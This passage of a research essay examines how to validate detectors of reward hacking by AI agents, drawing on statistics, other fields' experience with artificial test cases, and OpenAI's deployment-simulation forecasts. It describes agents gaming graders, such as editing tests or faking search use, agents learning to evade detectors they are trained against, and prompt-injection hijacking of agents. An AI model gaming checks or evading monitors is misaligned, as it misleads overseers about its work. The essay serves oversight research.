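There is a lot of evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the one with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company.

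Later studies also found that models make correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models that predicted future events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

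Shared wrong answers aren't quite the right measure for detectors, though. With only two possible verdicts, two detectors that are both wrong about a session always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same sessions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

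k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Established methods of combining votes, including a latent-class method, made up at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

A correlation of this size would badly distort capture-recapture estimates. Suppose two detectors catch 60 and 50 of 100 hacks, and their results on those hacks correlate at 0.391. They would share about 40 hacks, instead of the 30 expected if they were independent. Because of this larger overlap, the formula would estimate a total of 75 hacks instead of 100, and the detectors would seem to catch 80% and 67% of hacks when they really catch 60% and 50%.

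Asking the same model repeatedly is even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on a balanced set of test items, ten ratings by one model contained as much information as one or two independent ratings. An ordinary latent-class model fitted to such ratings underestimated error rates and gave confidence intervals that were too narrow.

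Some models allow for correlated errors. For example, the model in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lets the correlation between judges differ between positive and negative cases. These models are more flexible than ones that assume independent errors, but researchers still have to choose an assumption about how the errors are related, and unlabelled data can't fully test it.

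None of these studies measured the correlation between detectors' errors in hack detection, where it could be higher or lower. A team can probably reduce it by combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence. For example, Gabor and colleagues' hidden tests depend on what a program does, whereas a language model judge depends on what the transcript contains. Their errors have different causes, so the overlap between these two methods is more informative than the overlap between two language models. But both could still miss a hack that passes the hidden tests and isn't mentioned in the agent's commentary.

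### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

If a team can afford even a few hundred human labels, it can avoid assuming anything about how detectors' errors are related. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small random sample of human labels to measure a model's average error, then subtract that error from the model's results on the full dataset. For a rate such as the prevalence of hacks, the estimate is

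average machine label on N unlabelled sessions − average of (machine label − human label) on n labelled sessions,

where each label is 1 for a hack and 0 for a clean session.

Suppose reviewers label 500 random sessions from the running example. On average, they would find ten hacks and the detector would flag 33 sessions, so the detector overstates the rate by 23/500, or 4.6 percentage points. Subtracting this from its overall flag rate of 6.6% gives the true prevalence of 2%. The team doesn't need the benchmark's error rates, because it has measured the detector's net error on the sessions it cares about.

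The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of (machine − human) / n + variance of machine labels / N).

The first term usually dominates because n is much smaller than N, so the method helps when the machine's errors vary less than the true labels do. In the running example they vary more, because the detector makes 520 errors (490 false alarms and 30 misses) and there are only 200 hacks. Using the detector would widen the interval to ±2.0 points, compared with ±1.2 from the 500 human labels alone.

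*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by tuning the weight given to the machine labels. A weight of 0 ignores them, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Here the best weight is about 0.24, and the interval becomes ±1.1 points. With the detector's 10,000 labels added, 500 human labels give an interval as narrow as about 620 human labels would give alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do much better in this setting. Machine labels, however many there are, can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the machine's and the humans' labels. In the running example ρ² is about 0.20, so the limit is 1.26.

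Their main result is that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, and is right at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed. When the judge and the model make equally many errors, either is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree, and only a person can tell which.

In hack detection, the model being graded is the detector, which correctly classifies 94.8% of sessions in the running example. Suppose a second language model, the judge, grades the detector's verdicts with the same accuracy and independent errors. Each human label is then as informative as about 1.8 labels without the judge. If the two models share errors, the judge will approve some of the detector's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same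 company.

Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on two benchmarks. With right-or-wrong judgements, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when a leading model graded a much weaker one. One way around the limit they identify is to use a more accurate judge. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the graded model's errors, the maximum gain rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a fifth of the errors could make each human label as useful as up to ten. In hack detection, a judge could have this advantage if it had information the detector lacks, such as the results of rerunning the agent's code or a statement of what the evaluator wanted.

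Such a judge could help most with the missed hacks. Suppose a slow, expensive model reads all 9,340 unflagged sessions, catches 27 of the 30 missed hacks and raises five false alarms. Its labels would correlate closely enough with the truth to make each human label as informative as about four without the judge. But the judge makes only eight errors in 9,340 sessions, so a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about three times in four. The judge would then appear perfect, and the formula would give an interval that is much too narrow. With events this rare, the team would need a larger sample or a method such as the rule of three, which works even when reviewers find nothing.

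Prediction-powered inference still has a big advantage over latent-class models because the team can control whether its main assumption holds. That assumption is that the human-labelled sessions are a random sample from the population of interest. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* recommends this kind of method when researchers want a population rate and can label a random sample. It also says that when the machine's J is small, adding human labels helps more than adding machine ratings.

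### Planting hacks in live traffic

A team can also insert sessions with known hacks into the stream its detector monitors and count how many the detector catches. This requires far less reading than auditing unflagged sessions, because the team already knows where the hacks are.

Planted hacks test the whole monitoring process, not just the model. A detector that does well on a benchmark can fail in use because the software cuts long transcripts short, someone has changed the threshold, or tired reviewers dismiss correct flags. Planted hacks would reveal any of these faults. The team has to keep a private record of the planted sessions so that it can leave them out of its hacking statistics and training data, and the reviewers mustn't know which sessions are planted.

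The same result can be used to estimate the total number of natural hacks only if they are as easy to catch as planted ones. This is capture-recapture again, with the planted hacks as the marked sample. If the monitoring process catches 85% of planted hacks and also finds 170 natural ones, the estimate is 170 / 0.85 = 200 natural hacks, of which the team missed 30. But if the process really catches 60% of natural hacks, there are about 283, and the team missed about 113.

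Planting hacks in live traffic only partly answers the question raised by synthetic benchmarks, which is whether planted hacks resemble natural ones. The surrounding sessions now have a real format, length and subject, but the team still chooses and writes the hacks. It could copy natural hacks it has already found, but those are the kinds its detectors and reviewers can recognise.

To make the result more credible, the team can make harmless edits to other honest sessions by the same method and see whether the detector flags those too. If it does, it is probably responding to signs of editing. The team can also measure how often a judge can tell the planted sessions from real ones, as Kissane and colleagues did for audits. Even without these checks, a low catch rate is informative, because a process that misses half of the obvious hacks planted in its own traffic has a serious problem whatever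 natural hacks look like. A high catch rate shows that the process works on hacks the team thought of.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of unflagged sessions | Missed hacks, and so the true positive rate | Reviewers label correctly, and the sample is large enough to contain misses |
| Sampling by score, with reweighting | The same, usually with less reading | Every session has a known chance of selection above zero; the gain also requires few hacks among low scores |
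| Rogan–Gladen correction | Prevalence | The detector's benchmark error rates hold on real sessions |
| Capture-recapture | Total hacks and each detector's true positive rate | Reviewers have confirmed the finds, and finding a hack with one detector makes it no more likely that the other finds it |
| Latent-class model (Hui and Walter) | Prevalence and both error rates of each detector | Errors are independent given the true label, and error rates are the same in two populations with different prevalence |
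| Prediction-powered inference | Prevalence, or a detector's accuracy | Reviewers correctly label a random sample that is large enough to include the machine's errors |
| Planted hacks in live traffic | The true positive rate on planted hacks in working conditions | Natural hacks are as easy to catch as planted ones, if the team applies the rate to them |

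## What happened when other fields tested detectors on artificial cases?

Planted hacks can stand in for natural ones only if both are about equally easy to detect, and no published work on reward hacking has tested this cleanly. Researchers in network security, medicine, deepfake detection and software testing also lacked labelled real cases, so they tested their detectors on artificial or hand-picked ones. Other researchers later checked some of those tests against real data. The tests had misled people in the first three fields. They worked better in software testing, though less well than the most optimistic results suggested.

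### Simulated attacks on an air base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems, which watch computers or network traffic for signs of an attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the tests. Real traffic was private and real attack records were sensitive, so the laboratory synthesised both. It simulated the ordinary traffic of an Air Force base and ran scripted attacks against a few of the base's machines. *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* (Haines, Rossey and Lippmann, 2001) described both the traffic and the attacks as realistic. According to *Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (2000), the 1999 test included more than 200 instances of 58 types of attack, and the systems raised fewer than ten false alarms a day.

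McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that nobody had shown that detectors would raise false alarms at the same rate on simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic that can look just like an attack, such as malformed fragments and sudden floods of packets from badly written software. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory had included any of this in its simulation.

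The simulated base also had very little network traffic. McHugh calculated that it averaged between 8.8 and 51.4 kilobits per second on four days of the 1998 training data. A single university building with about 100 workstations averaged about 500. If the 1999 traffic was equally light and false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, ten a day on the simulated base would become roughly 100 to 570 a day in that building.

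The attacks had similar problems. The 1998 data contained 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine. In practice, probes were by far the most common kind of attack, so a detector's overall detection rate on this mix was weak evidence of its rate in use. Three machines received most of the attacks in the test data, and most of the others received only probes. A developer who noticed this could have reduced false alarms by setting a detector to watch only those three machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

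McHugh didn't run any detectors, so his critique doesn't show that the scores were too high. He answered "Perhaps and perhaps not" to the question of whether the artificial set-up affected the results. He argued that the laboratory had to show that it didn't, and that a small pilot study could have provided the evidence.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, found a definite flaw in the simulated data. Every packet carries a "time to live" number, which each router on its path lowers by one. The values 126 and 253 occurred only in attacks, while most ordinary packets had 127 or 254, probably because the simulation sent attacks and ordinary traffic from different machines. The difference had nothing to do with hostile intent, and a real attacker's packets wouldn't share it.

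This flaw mattered most for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset* includes two weeks of attack-free traffic for training them. A detector trained on this traffic could flag an attack because of an unfamiliar time-to-live value and be counted as having detected it.

Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation so that values previously unique to attacks also appeared in ordinary packets, and a detector could no longer use them to identify attacks. This method can remove artefacts that nobody has identified, but it requires care because a detector may still learn to treat the simulated and real traffic separately. The attacks are also still artificial, so the method can test whether a detector depends on the simulated background, but it can't measure the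 detection rate for real attacks.

In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) described the data as still widely used despite its known artefacts. They also found another artefact, extreme variation in the traffic over time.

Rankings can be unreliable too. McHugh quotes Stephen Moshier, an early researcher in word spotting (finding particular words in recorded speech), who said that comparisons between techniques were generally invalid because a different test collection gave a different result. The results became stable only when researchers used far more data. So even a laboratory that only wants to pick the better of two reward-hack detectors has to check that the order holds on other data.

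### Very ill patients and healthy volunteers

Medical researchers often first try a diagnostic test on people who clearly have a disease and people who are clearly well. The patients are real, but the selection is artificial, because doctors mostly need the test for people whose condition is uncertain.

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, asked why many tests had proved worthless after a promising start. One example was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that had seemed an excellent sign of bowel cancer. They argued that a study needs a broad range of patients, including people with mild disease and people with conditions that resemble it. Without these patients, a study can overstate how well a test detects the disease and rules it out, an error researchers now call spectrum bias.

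Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured its size. They analysed 184 studies of 218 tests and compared accuracy using the diagnostic odds ratio,

DOR = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)],

which is 1 for a useless test and rises as the test gets better. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group had odds ratios three times as high, on average, as studies of the people doctors would ordinarily test. The 95% confidence interval was 2.0 to 4.5.

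The detector used as an example throughout, with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, has a diagnostic odds ratio of about 108. If the benchmark exaggerated this threefold, the real value would be about 36. The loss could take several forms:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the benchmark | 85% | 5% | 26% |
| In use, if only detection suffers | 65% | 5% | 21% |
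| In use, if only false alarms increase | 85% | 14% | 11% |

Nobody knows whether a factor of three applies to reward hacking. It is an average across medical tests, and later work suggests it depends on how extreme the selected cases are. In *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (2006), Rutjes and colleagues examined 487 studies and found the greatest exaggeration, a factor of 4.9, in those that compared severe cases with healthy people. The confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so these studies alone don't establish any exaggeration.

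Reward-hacking researchers have seen something similar. METR's detectors did worse on MALT when the clean runs included some with other problems, such as giving up early. These runs are like patients who have a cough but not the disease being tested for. TRACE contains few such cases because it asked for exemplary benign transcripts and dropped disputed ones.

### Deepfakes that people had shared

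Deepfake detectors try to tell whether an image, video or recording is real. Researchers usually test them on fakes that they or other researchers made, where the labels are certain. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) instead uses media that circulated in 2024, collected from social media and from users of a deepfake detection service. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

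Chandra and colleagues ran leading open-source detectors on this collection and found that their AUROC was 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones that the team trained further on the new material, but neither group was as accurate as human forensic analysts.

The older benchmarks lacked newer methods of making fakes and much of the variety of real media. A detector that learns the traces left by one generation of software can fail on the next. Further training helped, which suggests that part of the problem was narrow training data rather than a limit on what such detectors can learn.

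The drop may differ in size for media in general. People tend to submit a video to a detection service because they find it suspicious, so the real videos in the collection may be unusually easy to mistake for fakes. That makes the collection a good test for the service, but someone scanning every upload to a video site would probably see fewer false alarms. A set of natural reward hacks and honest runs drawn from users' complaints would have the same limitation.

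### Small faults planted in programs

Programmers write collections of tests, called test suites, to find faults in their software. To measure how well a suite finds faults, researchers make many copies of the program, known as mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign replaced with a minus sign or a deleted statement. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. In this field, the test suite is the detector, the mutants are the planted cases, and the real cases are faults that programmers made by accident.

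Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 mutants of five Java programs with 357 real faults from the programs' public histories. When developers fixed a fault, they had usually also added or strengthened a test that would catch it. Just and colleagues could therefore compare test suites with and without that test, which gave them 480 pairs. If mutants resemble real faults, a test that catches the real fault should also catch some mutants that the suite had missed.

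The mutation score rose in 362 pairs, or 75%. Some of these gains occurred only because the new test ran more of the program. When it ran no additional code, the score rose in only 59% of pairs, and the new test caught just two more mutants on average.

For 73% of the real faults, the new test that caught the fault also caught at least one mutant that earlier tests had missed. Just and colleagues examined the remaining 95 faults by hand. Better rules for making mutants would probably have helped with 32 of them. No simple change could have produced a counterpart to the other 63, about 17% of all the faults. In 37 of these, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and fixing the fault meant modifying or rewriting it.

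This suggests that a benchmark might lack natural hacks that run through the agent's whole approach, such as designing a program around a weakness in the grader. Inserting a command that edits a test is a small local change, like a mutant, but these broader hacks are more like a wrong algorithm, and nobody can produce them by adding a line to an honest run.

Just and colleagues also used software to generate 35,141 test suites and checked whether those that caught a real fault had higher mutation scores. The suites that caught the fault scored higher for 182 of 194 faults, even when counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The average effect for each program ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. Like AUROC, this measure is roughly the chance that a suite that catches the fault has a higher mutation score than one that doesn't.

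### What happened when the suites were equally large

One tool's generated suites had 68 tests on average and another's had 6,929. A suite with more tests will usually catch more mutants and more real faults, even if its tests are no better.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) therefore controlled for test suite size. The study used 231 Java faults of the same kind and 68 faults from C programs, and repeatedly drew thousands of random test suites from a large pool. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and catching the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to about 0.05 to 0.20, so the mutation score explained at most about 4% of the variation.

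Most mutants behaved quite unlike the real fault. Papadakis and colleagues measured the similarity between each mutant and the fault by comparing which test suites caught them. Only about 1% of mutants had a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but half the faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more. The mutation score obscured these close matches by counting them together with many irrelevant mutants.

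The mutation score was still useful for picking the best suites. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring tenth of suites with random suites of the same size. The top suites were no better by a statistically significant margin for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. For the remaining faults, they were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

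A correlation averages over the whole range of scores, so it can be weak even when the gain at the top is large. If a higher mutation score makes little difference among mediocre test suites but a lot among excellent ones, the correlation will be low, but choosing the highest-scoring suite will still help.

For reward-hack detectors, the general capability of the underlying model could have the same effect as suite size in the software studies. Benchmark scores could then predict real detection well across a mix of weak and strong models, but much less well among equally capable ones. A laboratory choosing among equally capable models might still benefit from picking the top scorer, but the software results suggest that the gain would vary greatly between kinds of hack.

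Even these studies used only real faults that someone had found. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 fixes that developers had recorded and discarded those they couldn't reproduce with a test or separate from other changes. The comparison therefore can't show whether mutants resemble faults that nobody noticed. Natural hacks collected by searching have the same limitation, because they don't include hacks that the search missed.

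### Planted faults can be too hard or too easy

People who plant cases by hand may make them harder to detect than real ones. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect. The evidence on real faults was limited, since it came from 38 faults in one program of about 6,000 lines. Just and colleagues report that Namin and Kakarla repeated the work with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real faults in the same program.

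Automatic injection has produced the opposite error. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) tested eight fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding another program huge numbers of varied inputs until it crashes. The fuzzers ran for more than 80 years of processor time on 20 programs into which other software had injected bugs. They found many of the injected bugs but none of the 50 publicly recorded, naturally occurring bugs in the same programs.

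The injected bugs were probably easier to find because they tended to be close to the code that fuzzers reach most easily, while the natural bugs were elsewhere. Newer injection methods had made injected bugs harder to find, but they were still much easier to find than natural ones. Since every fuzzer scored zero on the natural bugs, the experiment couldn't show whether the fuzzers' ranking on injected bugs matched their ranking on natural ones.

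The direction of the error therefore depends on how people plant the cases, so a synthetic benchmark's score isn't a safe upper or lower limit on real performance. TRACE asked for subtle hacks, but its review process favoured recognisable ones. These choices push scores in opposite directions, and only tests on natural cases could show which had the larger effect.

### Which conditions reward-hacking benchmarks meet

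Mutants worked as well as they did partly because each mutant differs from the original program by only one change. Test suites also respond only to how a program behaves when it runs, so they can't pick up stylistic traces of how someone made the mutant. Most reward-hacking detectors read text, which can easily contain such traces.

| Condition that helped in other fields | TRACE | HackBench's synthetic cases |
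|---|---|---|
| Hacked and clean cases differ only in the hack | No. Separate prompts produced them | Nearly, if researchers add the unedited originals as clean runs |
| Clean cases include some that look suspicious | Partly. They describe careful work, though some take effort to recognise as clean | Unknown. The benchmark has no clean runs |
| Planted cases lie as deep as natural ones | Doubtful. Transcripts average about 26 messages | More likely. The surrounding runs are real and long |
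| Some planted cases behave like natural ones | Unknown | Unknown, though its 41 natural cases would allow a comparison |

Elicited hacks better satisfy the first condition because the same agent produces the hacked and honest runs in the same environment. They can still lack variety, as in Countdown-Code, where every hack removes the same check.

No benchmark in the table has evidence for the last condition, which Just and colleagues spent most of their effort on. The software results suggest that this condition needn't hold for every planted case. A few close imitations of natural hacks could make a benchmark useful, if researchers can identify them and keep hundreds of irrelevant cases from determining the score.

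### Agents can respond to their detectors

Tumours and software faults don't adapt to the tests used to find them. Intruders and makers of deepfakes do adapt, but they usually learn only whether an attempt worked. They rarely learn why the detector flagged them or see the record in which it found them.

An AI agent can get much more information about its detector. If developers penalise runs that the detector flags, the agent gets feedback on every attempt, and training favours whatever the detector misses. The model that summarised loan applications changed in this way after a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. A language model may also have learned from transcripts, lists of hacks and detector prompts published online.

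The comparison with medicine and software testing is too favourable to reward-hacking benchmarks in one respect. Researchers in those fields could improve an artificial test by adding harder clean cases or better imitations of known faults, while the real cases stayed the same. But when a developer trains an agent against a detector, the agent's real hacks change, and the only ones left may be those that the benchmark's makers didn't think to plant.

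## What study would show that benchmark scores predict real detection?

Such a study would score many detectors on a benchmark, then count how many of the natural hacks that later occur in real use each detector catches. No published study of reward hacking appears to have done this. The closest precedent is Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI described in June 2026 for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave and checking the forecast after release.

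### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After release, they measured the same rates in the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models.

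Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts, the list of behaviours, a two-week window for measuring real use, the scoring rule and the statistical tests. After the release, but before looking at the real results, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. Once they had seen the results, they found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured their method. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

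The main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The results didn't support it (p = 0.66). The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts from challenging prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For this comparison, the paper reports p-values of 0.13 with the first set of forecasts, 0.006 with the second set and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues don't treat the last result as confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

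The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecast. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concern extremist content, where the prompts had produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. None of the 13 cases involves reward hacking, because the challenging prompts cover only disallowed content.

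OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but that the worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with a browser tool while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

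Across all the behaviours and three of the models, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. A study of detectors would need a simple baseline for the same reason.

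Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any difference from its real rates must then come from the replay, not from a change in what users ask. The replay accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

### The test with public conversations

Outsiders can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

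Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ranked five models on each behaviour by their WildChat rates and by their real rates, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. The WildChat rates were least accurate for six behaviours closely tied to tool use, including calculator hacking, although GPT-5.1's WildChat rate for calculator hacking was similar to its real rate. The errors for these six were reportedly about 37 times larger than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the reported average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment behaviours, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

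### Why this doesn't validate detectors

Deployment Simulation forecasts how often models misbehave, not how well detectors work. The same GPT-5 graders labelled both the simulated and the real replies. If they caught only 60% of some behaviour in both sets, the forecast could match the measured rate while both were 40% too low. A study of detectors can't use labels like these, because it has to count the hacks that language models miss. If GPT-5 were also one of the detectors, it would get a perfect score against its own labels.

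OpenAI also ran the study, on data that nobody outside the company can relabel. Its main sample left out API traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where much of the reward hacking would occur. And the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Choosing the definition and the detectors

A study of detectors would start with one benchmark, one written definition of reward hacking and one population of real sessions, such as a company's coding-agent sessions over two months. The same definition has to apply to the benchmark and the real sessions, or detectors could fail only because the definition changed, as happened when Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on successful hacks and tested them on attempts. The researchers should also check the benchmark's labels first, so that the study measures only how the change from planted to natural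 hacks affects detection.

The choice of detectors can determine the result. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors of agents that an attacker has redirected by hiding instructions in text the agent reads. They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic transcripts, and tested them on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent runs. They also tested a prompted monitor, trained on neither set, with two language models.

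| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies (trained) | 0.999 | 0.520 |
| Step embeddings (trained) | 0.998 | 0.481 |
| Sequence of tool calls (trained) | 0.936 | 0.513 |
| Tools and behaviour (trained) | 0.879 | 0.473 |
| Behaviour only (trained) | 0.830 | 0.482 |
| Monitor using Llama 3.3 70B (prompted) | 0.856 | 0.930 |
| Monitor using Claude Sonnet 5.5 (prompted) | 0.817 | 0.934 |

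The two prompted detectors were among the three worst on AgentDrift but by far the best on AgentDojo. The rank correlation across all seven detectors is about −0.36, although the order of the trained detectors on AgentDojo is mostly noise. A study that included only trained detectors or only prompted ones would not have shown this reversal. A study of reward hacking should therefore include prompted models of several sizes from several companies, detectors trained on planted hacks, and methods that use other evidence, such as hidden tests.

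### Freezing the scores

The researchers then run every detector on the benchmark and fix each detector's model version, prompt, threshold and method for handling long transcripts, because changing any of these could change its later results. Before collecting any natural sessions, they register these settings, the planned analysis and a predicted true positive rate for each detector.

The researchers also need detectors that will still be available months later. Quan and colleagues couldn't finish testing Grok 4.1 Fast because it disappeared from the commercial service they were using. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models that they can run on their own computers.

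### Collecting natural sessions

Every natural session should take place after the freeze, so that nobody could have adjusted a detector to suit it. Suppose a company records 10,000 such sessions, of which 200 contain a hack, and runs every detector on all of them. The 1,500 sessions flagged by at least one detector contain 180 of the hacks, and the 8,500 flagged by none contain the other 20.

Reviewers read a random half of the flagged sessions and 1,000 of the unflagged ones. They can expect to find about 90 hacks in the first group and two in the second. To correct for the different shares read, each hack from the flagged group counts as 2 and each from the unflagged group as 8.5. Using every detector's flags to select sessions prevents any single detector from determining which hacks enter the study.

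Researchers who only want to rank the detectors could skip checking the unflagged sessions. Suppose one detector catches 150 of 200 known hacks (75%) and another catches 120 (60%). If every detector missed another 100 hacks, the true rates would be 50% and 40%, but the ranking would be the same.

If natural hacks are too scarce, replaying old sessions through a newer agent could provide more. But another model has to imitate the agent's tool responses. Williams and colleagues gave that model the original session, a copy of the codebase and a database of past tool responses. A judge comparing real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to chance, compared with 11.6% without these aids. Hacks from replays still aren't quite natural, so the study should report them separately.

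### Labelling without seeing the scores

At 20 minutes per session, two people could each read all 1,750 sampled sessions in about 1,170 hours of combined work. They need to know what the person who set the task wanted, and they should be able to rerun the agent's code. They should label each session without knowing any detector's score or whether the session came from the flagged group. A language model could help them find relevant passages, but it shouldn't decide the label or be one of the detectors in the study.

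When the reviewers disagree about a session, a third person can decide. The study should report results with and without the disputed sessions. If excluding them changes the ranking of detectors, the definition of reward hacking may be too vague to support a conclusion.

### Finding out why a detector fails

If a detector does worse on natural hacks than on the benchmark, the researchers can help explain why with a third set of transcripts, made by inserting benchmark-style hacks into clean sessions from the same company. Suppose the detector catches 85% of hacks on the benchmark, 70% of those inserted into real sessions and 50% of natural ones. The 15-point drop comes from the change in surroundings, and the further 20-point drop comes from differences between planted and natural hacks.

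Real sessions may also contain too little evidence for any detector to recognise the hacks. Abbasi and colleagues checked for this by training the same five kinds of detector on AgentDojo itself. These detectors' AUROCs on other AgentDojo tasks ranged from 0.741 to 0.996, so for most of them the evidence was present and the problem was the move between benchmarks. A study of prompted detectors could have reviewers label a sample using only the information that the detectors had. If the reviewers couldn't recognise the hacks either, the detectors' failure wouldn't show a fault in the benchmark.

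### What to compare

Comparing how detectors rank on the benchmark and on natural hacks shows whether a laboratory could use the benchmark to choose a good detector. Besides the rank correlation, the researchers should report how many natural hacks the benchmark's top-scoring detector catches compared with the best detector in the study, because a benchmark can rank weak detectors correctly and still give the top score to a detector that isn't the best.

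The study should compare true positive rates at each detector's frozen threshold and again at a new threshold that flags 5% of clean real sessions. The prompted monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested with Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows why both comparisons are necessary. It caught 87% of hijacked runs on AgentDrift with a 31% false positive rate, and 88% on AgentDojo with a 4% false positive rate. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 5% at the AgentDrift rates and 32% at the AgentDojo rates. Someone who relied on the AgentDrift result would reject a detector that might be usable after a check on local data.

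The clean sessions also have to resemble those in real use. One of the trained detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious.

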